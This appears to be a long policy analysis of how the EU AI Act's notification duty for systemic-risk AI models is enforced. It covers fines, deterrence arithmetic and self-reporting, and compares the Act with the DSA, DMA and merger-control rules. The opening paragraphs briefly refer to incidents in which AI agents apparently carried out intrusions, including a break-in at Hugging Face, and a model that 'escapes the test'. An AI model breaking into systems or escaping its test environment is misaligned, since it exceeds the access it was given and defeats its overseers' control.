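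By November, Virkkunen said that the firms had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the firms themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

A failure to notify a model is harder to detect than a break-in, which the victim may notice and make public, as Hugging Face did. An unreported training run has no such victim, and a firm that doesn't count compute carefully may not know that it has anything to report. If the Commission needs a second round of questions to count widely reported intrusions, it is unlikely to notice on its own that a developer has passed 10^25 FLOP without disclosing it.

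### Doubts about the Office's reach

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market.

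The lawyers' objection is weaker in the Hugging Face incident than it first appears, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model together with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already its flagship product. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also concludes that this incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. An escape that involved only an unreleased model would be a much harder case for the Commission.

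The official's reply is a problem because the upper-tier duties can begin months before release. Virkkunen herself has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover the whole lifecycle. If the Commission does not apply the rules during testing, the Office will have little to enforce in the period that early notification is meant to let it supervise. The official may have meant only that a contained test is not itself an incident. The Commission should clarify this, because a provider could cite the statement to refuse access to an unreleased model.

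Other critics accept the powers but doubt that the Commission will use them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years, and that the Office should focus its small staff on the few firms with the most capable models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in early October. Virkkunen answers that the Commission has the tools it needs and can draw on the scientific panel's advice.

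Touzet's advice makes sense for reducing risk, since the best-known developers probably have the most dangerous models, but it helps less with finding missing notifications. OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly claim to be outside the upper tier, and the Office already talks to both. The doubtful cases are more likely to be firms just above the threshold or efficient developers below it, which a team of 38 would reach last. It would take the Office little work to send every known provider a short standard question asking for its largest training total and the inputs behind it. A firm that answered falsely could be fined even if the Office could not yet prove that the firm should have notified.

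## Penalties for failing to notify

The European Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it of a systemic-risk model. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### What the Commission has to show

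Article 101 provides for fines for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, not carrying out measures the European Commission has requested, and denying access for an evaluation. Failing to notify breaks Article 52(1), and the Commission's guidelines confirm that it can lead to a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets one cap for all four violations.

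A provider can be penalized only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The Act does not define these words, but EU competition law uses them too. There, the Court of Justice treats a firm as at least negligent if it could not have been unaware of the nature of its conduct, even if it relied on bad legal advice.

A firm has acted intentionally if its own forecast shows 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and it knows about the duty but does not notify. If engineers extend a training run and nobody recalculates the total, the firm is probably negligent, because under the guidelines, providers should monitor their compute throughout. A firm that carefully estimated 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and notified as soon as it discovered a higher total has a good defence, even if its model had already been in the upper tier for some weeks.

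When it sets the amount of a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the provider made under the code of practice or to resolve the Commission's concerns about a model's systemic risks.

The Commission apparently cannot impose daily penalties on a provider that fails to notify. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rule on setting amounts, but only empowers the Commission to impose fines. The Commission can, however, impose periodic penalty payments in relation to certain AI systems, including those that a firm builds on its own model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

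### How one omission becomes several breaches

Suppose the firm in the 16,000-chip example never files the notification due on 16 March, and the Commission finds out on 1 October, when the notification is six and a half months late. If the Commission then designates the model under Article 52(1), the upper-tier duties are backdated to 27 March, when training passed 10^25 FLOP. If the firm has also failed to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and secure it against cyberattack, it has been in breach of those duties for about six months.

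It is unclear whether the 3% cap applies to each breach or to all of them together. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the cap is €60 million. If the Commission could fine the missing notification and the missing safety work separately, the total could reach €120 million. The firm would argue that Article 101 sets one limit for infringing "the relevant provisions", in the plural, and that two maximum fines for essentially one omission would be disproportionate.

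The upper-tier duties do not depend on the notification, so a firm can miss the deadline and still comply with everything else. If a signatory of the code of practice tested and secured its model properly but missed the deadline because its lawyers did not know about the training run, it has committed only one breach.

### Late, wrong and incomplete notifications

A late notification stops the delay from growing but does not undo the breach. If the firm files on 10 April instead of 16 March, the AI Office loses 25 days when it could have talked to the firm during training. The breach is minor if the firm met its upper-tier duties from 27 March. The firm can probably still contest the classification, because Article 52(2) allows arguments "with its notification" and does not require the notification to be on time.

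It is less clear how Article 101 applies to a false notification. Suppose the firm files on time but reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^25, to make its rebuttal look stronger. The false figure still puts the model over the threshold, which is all Article 52(1) requires the notification to show. Article 101 also covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but that phrase follows a reference to formal information requests and may apply only to them. The Commission can avoid this uncertainty by asking for the compute figure again in a formal request, because it can clearly fine the firm for repeating the false number there.

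A notification that gives a compute figure but no method is incomplete under the guidelines. The Office would most likely ask for the method, and a large fine would be hard to justify if the firm supplied it promptly.

### Conduct before August 2026

The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines. Under the guidelines, the Commission will fine providers "who are not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. A firm that missed a September 2025 deadline therefore corrected its mistake in time if it notified in January 2026, but could be fined if it had still not notified by 2 August 2026.

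The firm that failed to notify could argue that its breach was complete when the two weeks ran out in 2025, before the power to fine existed. The EU courts similarly treat failure to notify a merger as a breach that happens at a single moment. The Commission could answer that the breach continues until the firm notifies, because the Office needs the information just as much after the deadline. The guidelines fit the Commission's answer better, but no court has ruled on it. Even if the firm won, the Commission could fine it for neglecting the upper-tier duties after 2 August 2026, because those duties clearly continue for as long as the model is in use.

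The Commission would be legally safer counting the duration of any breach only from 2 August 2026, because a fine for the earlier months would punish conduct from before it had the power to impose fines.

Failing to give notice of a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 is probably not yet a breach, because the transition period for those models runs until August 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models qualify for the transition period and to document their reasoning.

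### From opening to decision

Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the fining procedure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The AI Office will usually talk to the provider before using this procedure. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice".

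If those talks with the firm that never notified fail, the Commission can send information requests and evaluate the model before it opens a fining case. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can also order interim measures at this stage, such as keeping the model off the market. Interim measures require only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. A missing notification would rarely be urgent in itself, but it could be if the unreported model had also enabled a serious cyberattack.

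After opening the case, the Commission sends the firm its preliminary findings. The firm has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for an extension before the deadline passes. The reply is limited to 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. In a dispute about compute, the firm would use the reply to explain which operations count and put the cluster's scheduling records in an annex.

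The firm can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. As a rule, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the firm has named in advance can see the rest of the file unredacted, and they may not share it with the firm. This could make it harder for the firm to argue that its model is behind the frontier. If the file contains rivals' unpublished test results, the firm's own engineers, who know its model best, may be unable to check whether the comparison is fair.

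The Commission then either imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if the firm gave it incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The regulation sets no deadline for a decision apart from the limitation periods. If the firm appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the five years start when the breach ends. Every investigative step, such as an information request, restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If the firm notifies, and meets its other duties, in October 2027, the Commission has until October 2032 to fine it. If the Office sends an information request in March 2029, the deadline moves to March 2034. Further steps could extend it to October 2037, or later if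 the case goes to court. Once a fining decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the money, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

By 4 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine or fining proceeding under Article 101. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Punto Informatico both described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the steps on record are the information requests about the summer's incidents, which did not concern missing notifications.

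### When a fine is large enough to deter

The maximum fine is €15 million for any firm with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is three quarters of a year's sales. When national authorities fine small firms under the Act, the lower of the two limits applies. Article 101 has no such rule, so only the requirement that fines be proportionate protects a small provider from a ruinous fine.

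For larger firms, the fine may be too small to deter. A firm that cares only about money will notify if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is greater than what it saves by staying silent:

p × F > S

Here p is the chance of a fine, F is its amount and S is the saving. If a firm with a turnover of €2 billion saves €10 million, even the maximum fine deters it only if:

p > 10 / 60 ≈ 17%

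| Turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter a €10 million saving |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 67% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 67% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 17% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 1.7% |

A firm saves the €10 million only if it also skips the evaluations, security work and staff that the upper tier requires. The notification itself is a short document, so a firm that does all the other work anyway gains almost nothing by failing to notify.

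The percentages in the table assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If it fined the €2 billion firm only €15 million, the chance of detection would have to be 67%, and a fine of €8 million would not deter the firm even if detection were certain. The Commission also does not fine every firm it catches. Under the EU's platform law, the Digital Services Act, 20 preliminary findings had led to fines on only three firms, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, though some cases are still open. If half of the detected cases ended in a maximum fine, the chance of detection would have to exceed 33%.

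Delay weakens deterrence further. A fine of €60 million paid in four years is worth about €44 million today to a firm that discounts future costs at 8% a year, which raises the required chance of a fine to 23%. Rapid growth has the opposite effect. If "the preceding financial year" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, a firm that grows from €2 billion to €6 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €180 million, and a 6% chance would be enough to deter it.

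The fine may also be the smaller part of a firm's losses. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model earns €300 million a year in the EU, a three-month withdrawal costs €75 million in sales, more than the maximum fine for the €2 billion firm. Customers that must prove to their own regulators that their software is compliant might leave for good. The firm also saves money by not notifying only until the Commission finds out, because it then has to do the safety work for any model it keeps on the market. Since the duties are backdated, the firm will have committed further breaches as well.

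These losses matter most to well-known firms with large sales in Europe. A small developer that gives away an open model has few EU sales to lose, and if it has no assets in the EU, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine. The Office is also least likely to discover a failure to notify by firms like this.

### Why a voluntary late report should cost less

A firm that discovers it has missed the deadline has to decide whether to report itself. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this kind of choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If firms that confess pay the same fine as those the regulator catches, a firm that cares only about money will stay silent, because it might then pay nothing. Kaplow and Shavell showed that a regulator can do better by charging firms that report themselves slightly less than the expected fine for staying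 silent, which is the full fine multiplied by the chance of being caught.

Take the €2 billion firm and a 20% chance of a €60 million fine. If it stays silent, it expects to pay:

0.20 × €60 million = €12 million

If the Commission fined self-reporting firms just under €12 million, this firm would do better to report. Breaking the rule would still be unprofitable, because the fine would exceed the €10 million saving. The Office would have one fewer firm to look for, and the firm would pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger one.

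For notifications, the discount has to be somewhat larger, because a firm that reports itself must also start meeting the upper-tier duties. Suppose €4 million of the €10 million saving is still to come. The firm loses that €4 million for certain if it reports, but only if the Commission catches it otherwise. To make reporting worthwhile, the fine has to be below:

0.20 × (€60 million + €4 million) − €4 million = €8.8 million

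That is still more than the €6 million the firm has saved so far, so it could not profit by deliberately delaying its notification. If late reporters paid nothing, firms could profit by ignoring the two-week deadline and notifying only when they expected the Office to find out.

The discount should therefore be largest for a firm that notifies before the Office has any reason to suspect it, and should shrink as the risk of discovery grows. Once the Office has sent the firm an information request about its compute, the chance of a fine might be 70%. The firm would then expect to pay €42 million if it stayed silent, so a much smaller discount would be enough to make it confess.

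Unlike Article 99, which governs fines by national authorities, Article 101 does not list self-reporting among the factors that set a fine. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, Article 99 requires those authorities to consider how they learned of the breach, how far the firm cooperated, and what it gained financially. The Commission can still reward a voluntary report under Article 101, since a breach that the firm ended itself is shorter and probably less serious, and coming forward suggests carelessness more than intent.

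A firm that has missed the deadline needs to be able to predict how much notifying will reduce its fine, but the Commission has published no policy on late notifications. The Commission has long had a leniency policy for cartels, under which the first member to confess can escape a fine entirely. A similar notice for the AI Act could promise a fixed reduction to any provider that notifies before the AI Office contacts it. For now, notifying immediately limits the length of the breach and probably preserves the right to a rebuttal, but a lawyer cannot tell a client how much it will reduce the fine.

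## User counts and rebuttals under the EU's platform laws

The AI Act's procedure is too new to show how firms behave when their own figures determine which rules apply to them, but two EU laws on online platforms have used similar procedures since 2023. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and other risks on large services, which it identifies by the user counts they publish. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", firms that other businesses depend on to reach customers online. These firms must notify the Commission and can argue against designation, much as under the AI Act.

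### Counting users under the DSA

Article 24(2) of the DSA requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly active users in the EU at least once every six months. Under Article 33 (Council of the EU, 2022), the Commission designates any service with 45 million or more users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The service must then assess and reduce its systemic risks, pay for outside audits and give researchers access to data.

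The average covers the past six months. If a platform has 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50 million users in successive months, its average is exactly 45 million and it qualifies, although it had fewer users than that in the first three months.

Deciding who counts as a user is harder. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) includes traders, advertisers and anyone who sees content on a platform, whether or not they have an account or buy anything. A search engine counts only people who submit a query and see the results. Firms may leave out bots if they can identify them.

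Someone who visits on both a phone and a laptop should count once, but the guidance does not allow firms to track people to find duplicates. A site without logins therefore has to guess how many devices the average visitor uses. If 60 million devices visit the site each month, an assumption of 1.3 devices per visitor gives about 46 million users, enough to qualify, while 1.4 gives about 43 million, which is too few. Outsiders would struggle to show that either assumption was unreasonable.

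The Commission can settle such questions by adopting a binding counting method, but it first issued non-binding guidance. In September 2025, the fashion retailer Zalando was still complaining that the lack of a common method led to "incoherent, uneven application of the law", Euronews reported.

### The first reports

The first user counts were due on 17 February 2023. Some firms gave precise numbers, including YouTube (401.7 million) and Airbnb (30.6 million), according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation*. Spotify published only "less than 45 million". Table.Media's *DSA* (2023) reports that Amazon and Apple likewise said only whether they were above or below the threshold. A Commission spokesman objected, saying "a number is a number".

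Reporting a vague user count did not help a firm above the 45 million threshold. Amazon published that its store had more than 45 million users, and the Commission sent it preliminary findings five days later, according to the judgment in Amazon's case from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025). But a service that reports "less than 45 million" could have 44 million users or 10 million, so outsiders can't tell which services to watch.

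Pornhub reported 33 million users in that first round, 12 million below the threshold, yet Euronews lists it among the platforms the Commission has since designated. The first count could still have been accurate, but only if the site's audience then grew by more than a third.

The Commission does not have to accept a platform's user count. Article 24(3) lets it ask how the firm calculated the number and what data it used, and Article 33(4) lets it base a designation on any other information it has. The firm then gets 10 working days to comment. The Commission can also designate a firm that publishes no count.

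A platform's own user count can put it above the threshold for designation. Roblox, the gaming platform, estimated in 2026 that it had 46.6 million users, only 1.6 million above the threshold, and the Commission designated it in August. A slightly different assumption about duplicate visitors might have kept its estimate below 45 million.

### Zalando and the users it could not separate

Zalando sells its own stock alongside products from other sellers in its Partner Programme. It disputed whether visitors interested only in its own stock should count. The Commission counted all visitors when it designated Zalando on 25 April 2023, and Zalando challenged the decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025) announced the dismissal on 3 September 2025.

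The judges agreed with Zalando that it was not an online platform when it sold its own goods, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*. Only people exposed to its partners' products therefore had to be counted. But Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen those products, so the Commission could treat all visitors as exposed. The court upheld the resulting figure of more than 83 million, RTÉ reported.

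To get below the threshold, Zalando would have had to show that at least 38 million of its 83 million visitors, or 46%, had seen nothing from a partner. That would be difficult on a site that mixes partners' products with its own on the same pages. Zalando said it would appeal, but the higher court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

The same approach would solve a problem with training compute. The firm with poor records in the earlier example could not show how many of its unexplained operations were used for experiments that do not count toward the threshold. If the AI Office could treat all the unexplained operations as training, the model would be over the threshold and the firm would gain nothing by keeping bad records.

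A court might not extend the reasoning that far. Almost anyone who browses a shop that also sells partners' products will see one of them, so it is realistic to assume that every visitor did. Developers spend a lot of compute on experiments, so it is less realistic to assume that none of the unexplained operations went there. The Commission could still use a milder version of the rule that requires a firm to produce its scheduling records if it wants to exclude any operations.

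### ChatGPT and the wait for a decision

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated an AI chatbot under the DSA for the first time. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* names ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. The designation covers ChatGPT as a service and does not determine whether the models behind it are systemic-risk models.

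OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. That is more than three times the threshold, so the count was hardly in doubt. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some of ChatGPT's users use search. Someone who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a letter may never do so, and OpenAI has to separate the two groups, which Zalando could not do.

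According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines since 2024. But the Commission still had to decide whether to designate it, and the DSA sets no deadline for that decision. Before the designation, GDN Online quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that officials were still "assessing" figures from OpenAI that were already above 45 million. The Commission designated ChatGPT five months after the end of the period that the 159.1 million figure covers, whereas it designated Zalando less than ten weeks after the first reports were due.

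The extra duties start four months after the Commission tells the firm of its decision, so a slow decision delays them. ChatGPT's were due to start at the end of December 2026. The Commission must end a designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a full year.

### Notifying as a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) defines a gatekeeper by three general requirements in Article 3(1). Article 3(2) presumes that a firm meets each requirement if it passes certain numerical thresholds.

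| Requirement | Presumed if the firm has |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and consumers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
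| An entrenched and durable position | Met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years |

A firm that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the firm. Firms must use a standard form, which the Commission adopted in April 2023, before the first notifications were due. There is no public equivalent of this form under the AI Act.

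The DMA's counting rules are in an annex to the law, so they bind firms, unlike the DSA's guidance. A firm must report the number of users who log in, if it has that data, and a separate measure that includes people who do not. It can leave out a highly unusual month but not a regular event such as an annual sale. It must explain its method and any risk of overcounting or undercounting. If the Commission doubts the result, the firm must provide data based on another measure.

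Article 13 also forbids firms from splitting a service to stay below the thresholds. If a marketplace with 60 million users moved half of them to a second website, the Commission could still designate its owner.

The first notifications were due by 3 July 2023, according to the European Commission (2022). Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act* that the Commission designated six firms as gatekeepers for 22 services in September 2023 and added Booking.com in May 2024. The two-month deadline seems to have worked, but these firms could hardly have gone unnoticed. Investors follow the value of a €75 billion company every day, and a service with 45 million users is well known. That record is poor evidence of how promptly an AI developer will report a training run that nobody outside the firm knows about.

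Under Article 30(3) of the DMA, the Commission can fine a firm up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for failing to notify or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information for a designation. For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €200 million, a third of the €600 million that the AI Act allows. The DMA's larger fines, up to 10% of turnover, apply only to gatekeepers that break their substantive duties.

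The DMA's cap is lower, but its wording is clearer. It lists failing to notify and giving false information as separate violations, whereas under the AI Act it is uncertain whether a false figure in a notification is punishable in itself. Under the DMA, the Commission can also order a firm to supply information and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does not. The Commission does not appear to have fined any firm for failing to notify under the DMA.

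### ByteDance's rebuttal

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, notified the Commission in 2023 and argued that it should not be designated a gatekeeper. It did not dispute that it met the thresholds, but said the figures gave a misleading picture of its position in Europe. It relied on Article 3(5), which makes an exception for firms that meet the thresholds but not the general requirements.

The Commission rejected the arguments without further investigation. According to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), the Commission found that they were not substantiated enough "manifestly to call into question" the presumptions. The court upheld the decision on 17 July 2024.

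ByteDance's most direct argument was that its high market value came mainly from its business in China and that its turnover in the EU was low. The court accepted the Commission's answer that a high global value, combined with a large number of European users, reflected the firm's financial capacity and its potential to make money from those users.

ByteDance also described TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Google, which had copied its short videos. According to Kroet, the court answered that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had since quickly consolidated and even strengthened its position. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (2024) lists several other arguments, including that TikTok had no wider ecosystem of services and that its users also used rival networks.

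A developer that contests its compute would often argue as ByteDance did, accepting the figure but claiming that it means less than usual. For instance, it might say that it trained its model inefficiently. ByteDance's explanation of its market value failed because the number of European users contradicted it. A claim of inefficient training would fail in the same way if the model's test scores were close to those of the leading models.

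ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. It argued that it only had to "call into question" its status, not disprove it, according to Crofts (2026), in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* reports ByteDance's objection that the lower court had merged separate tests into one requiring a high degree of plausibility, which hardly any firm could meet. ByteDance said that arguments should be enough if they are relevant to the presumption and supported by evidence, even if that evidence is not conclusive.

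The dispute matters because the DMA has two stages. If a firm manifestly calls the presumptions into question, the Commission may open a market investigation, in which the firm still has to show that it does not meet the general requirements. If the court demands near-proof at the first stage, there is little left for the investigation to decide. But if any relevant evidence were enough, every large firm could delay its designation by several months, and the presumption would save the Commission little work.

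At the hearing, TikTok's lawyer also said that 70% to 80% of its users were on several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok, according to CNA's *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*.

On 15 October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an Advocate General who advises the court, recommended that it dismiss the appeal. The judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. The court did not appear to have published a judgment by early December.

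The judgment could affect AI developers directly, because the Commission's guidelines use the same "manifestly" phrase for rebuttals under the AI Act. But Article 52 of the Act doesn't provide for a market investigation, so a developer that fails the test loses its only set opportunity to contest the classification. That would be a reason to apply the test less strictly to AI models. However, the Act also requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks, which supports a strict test because it is closer to the standard at the end of a DMA investigation.

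The case has also lasted more than three years since the designation. TikTok said in 2024 that it had already taken measures to comply, so the rules had an effect before the case was over. An AI model may be obsolete before a dispute of that length ends. The developer would then be arguing mainly about fines and the requirements for its next model.

### The services that stayed out

In September 2023 the Commission accepted other firms' arguments that Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, even though the services met the thresholds. It did so within the normal period and without a market investigation.

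The Commission also opened market investigations into four services whose owners had submitted rebuttals, EUbusiness reported at the time. These were Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. In February 2024, about five months later, the Commission decided not to designate any of them. Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged the Edge decision in court.

The Commission had already designated the owners of these services, except Samsung, as gatekeepers for other products. It judges each service separately, so Microsoft's size did not make Bing an important gateway. A large AI developer could similarly argue that one of its models is unremarkable even if another leads the world.

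Bing is probably the most useful precedent for AI developers. It had enough users to pass the thresholds, but Google's search engine was so much larger that few businesses depended on Bing to reach customers. Similarly, the hypothetical model with a forecast score of 59, against at least 78 for the leaders, passed a numerical threshold but is far behind the products that the threshold was meant to identify. TikTok is more like a model that scores 76, whose developer can point to stronger rivals but cannot credibly claim to be far behind them.

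### Comparing the platform laws with the AI Act

| | DSA | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm counts | Users | Users, and turnover or market value | Training compute |
| Who receives the figure | The public | The Commission | The Commission |
| Time limit for the decision | None | 45 working days, or about five months more with an investigation | None for a rebuttal |
| When the duties begin | Four months after designation | Six months after designation | When the model meets the condition |

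Outsiders can estimate a platform's user numbers from public surveys, web traffic, app downloads and the audience size it offers advertisers. These estimates are rough but often good enough. An outsider who put Zalando's 83 million visitors 30% too low would still get about 58 million, which is above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. By contrast, Epoch's range for GPT-4's training compute included the AI Act's threshold, so it left open whether the model exceeded it.

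Outside estimates of users are not much better when a platform is near the threshold. With an error of 30% either way, an estimate for Roblox could be anywhere from 33 million to 61 million users. The Commission then depends on the firm's own data, as it does for compute, but it knows which firm to ask. It may not know which developer to ask about an unreleased AI model, and outsiders cannot test the model's capabilities unless the developer lets them.

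Platforms report their user counts under the DSA every six months, which makes a suspicious change easier to notice. If a platform reported 52 million users, then 55 million, then 44 million, journalists and rivals would ask what had happened. An AI developer reports its compute once, in confidence, and outsiders have no earlier figure to compare it with.

Under the DMA's time limits, even a failed rebuttal can delay a firm's duties by months and save it a good deal of money. Suppose a firm sends a complete notification on 1 March 2027. The Commission has to decide by early May, and the firm's duties begin in early November. If its rebuttal is strong enough to trigger an investigation, the Commission should aim to finish by early October. If the rebuttal then fails, the duties would start in April 2028, or later if the investigation misses that target.

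Under the AI Act, the upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's rebuttal, so a provider gains no time by filing one that fails. A slow decision disadvantages a provider with a good case, because it must meet those duties while it waits.

### What the AI Act borrowed and what it left out

Like the DMA, the AI Act uses a numerical threshold to presume a quality that is hard to measure, and lets the firm contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. Both laws let the Commission designate a firm or model below the threshold, and both let it act when nobody has notified it. Both also use a figure of 10,000 business users, although in the AI Act it is only one factor in designation. The Commission must publish a list under the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA, but it does not appear to have published one for systemic-risk models yet.

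Platforms report the users they already have. The AI Act goes further and requires developers to give notice before they meet the threshold, based on the compute they expect to use. Earlier notice suits AI training because a run may take two months, while a platform's audience usually takes years to build.

The AI Act sets no deadline for deciding on rebuttals, and of the things it left out, this would be the most useful. The DMA's 45 working days would be short for a dispute about capabilities, but the Commission could have a few months for difficult cases, as it does for market investigations. The upper-tier duties would still apply in the meantime, so a rebuttal would not delay them for an AI developer as it can for a gatekeeper.

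A binding counting method would also help, because the rules on synthetic data and discarded experiments are only in the Commission's guidelines. The view that later versions belong to the same model is also only in the guidelines, and it partly serves the same purpose as the DMA's ban on splitting services.

The DSA ends a designation after a year below the user threshold, and the DMA requires the Commission to review every gatekeeper at least once every three years. The AI Act has no similar way to release a model that was classified because of its compute, however far behind the frontier it falls. A review every year or two would better match how quickly models become outdated, though the Commission would have to keep the duties for an old model that was still dangerous.

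The platform laws' grace periods would suit frontier AI models poorly. An online shop changes little when it passes 45 million visitors, so its owner can reasonably have four or six months to prepare. But a new AI model can pose its greatest risks in its first weeks, before others have had time to find its weaknesses and defend against them. Six months without duties could also cover most of the time before the developer replaces the model.

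## Merger filing as a model for AI notification

Unlike the platform laws and the AI Act, merger control makes firms wait before they go ahead. Companies planning a large merger or takeover work out for themselves whether they have to notify a competition authority. If they do, they must not complete the deal until the authority clears it or a waiting period ends, a rule known as a standstill. Closing the deal too early, or acting as if it had closed, is called "gun-jumping". The American system dates from 1976 and the EU's from 1989, so both have decades of cases.

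### Who has to file, and how long they wait

The EU Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) uses turnover to determine which mergers firms must report. Under its main test, firms must notify the European Commission if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in EU turnover. An exception applies if each firm earns more than two thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. A second test with lower thresholds covers deals that affect at least three member states.

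Under the American Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act), whether firms must file depends mainly on the value of the deal. The threshold is $133.9 million, according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* (2026). For deals up to $535.5 million, it also depends on the size of the firms. One must have sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million, according to JD Supra's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds, HSR Filing Fees*.

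In the EU, the Commission has 25 working days to clear a simple deal and another 90 if it has serious doubts. Extensions can bring the total to 160 working days, or about 32 weeks. If the Commission misses its deadline, the deal counts as cleared. In the U.S., firms must normally wait 30 days before closing a deal. If the agencies ask for more information, the U.S. Code lets them extend the wait until 30 days after the firms supply it. The end of the wait is not an approval, and the agencies can still sue to undo the deal years later.

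The EU deadline for reviewing a merger starts only when the notification is complete, so a firm that wants to close a deal quickly has a reason to send everything at once. A provider that notifies under the AI Act gains no such advantage from a thorough filing, because it can keep training either way.

The Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for failing to notify or for closing a merger before approval, and up to 1% for incorrect or misleading information in a notification. The HSR Act sets a maximum penalty for each day of violation, currently $53,088. This figure normally rises with inflation every January, but the White House budget office cancelled this year's increase in its memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The law firm Akerman gave the same figure in September.

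### Acting before clearance

The telecoms group Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal in 2014. According to JD Supra, before the Commission cleared the deal, Altice had the power to decide PT Portugal's commercial strategy, sometimes used it, and received sensitive information about the company. In 2018 the Commission fined Altice €124.5 million, half for failing to notify in time and half for breaching the standstill.

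Two appeals reduced the total only slightly. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* reports that the General Court cut one of Altice's two fines by a tenth, or €6.22 million, in 2021 because Altice had informally told the Commission about the deal before and just after signing. The Court of Justice took off another €3.1 million in November 2023, according to White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A*, leaving a total of about €115.2 million.

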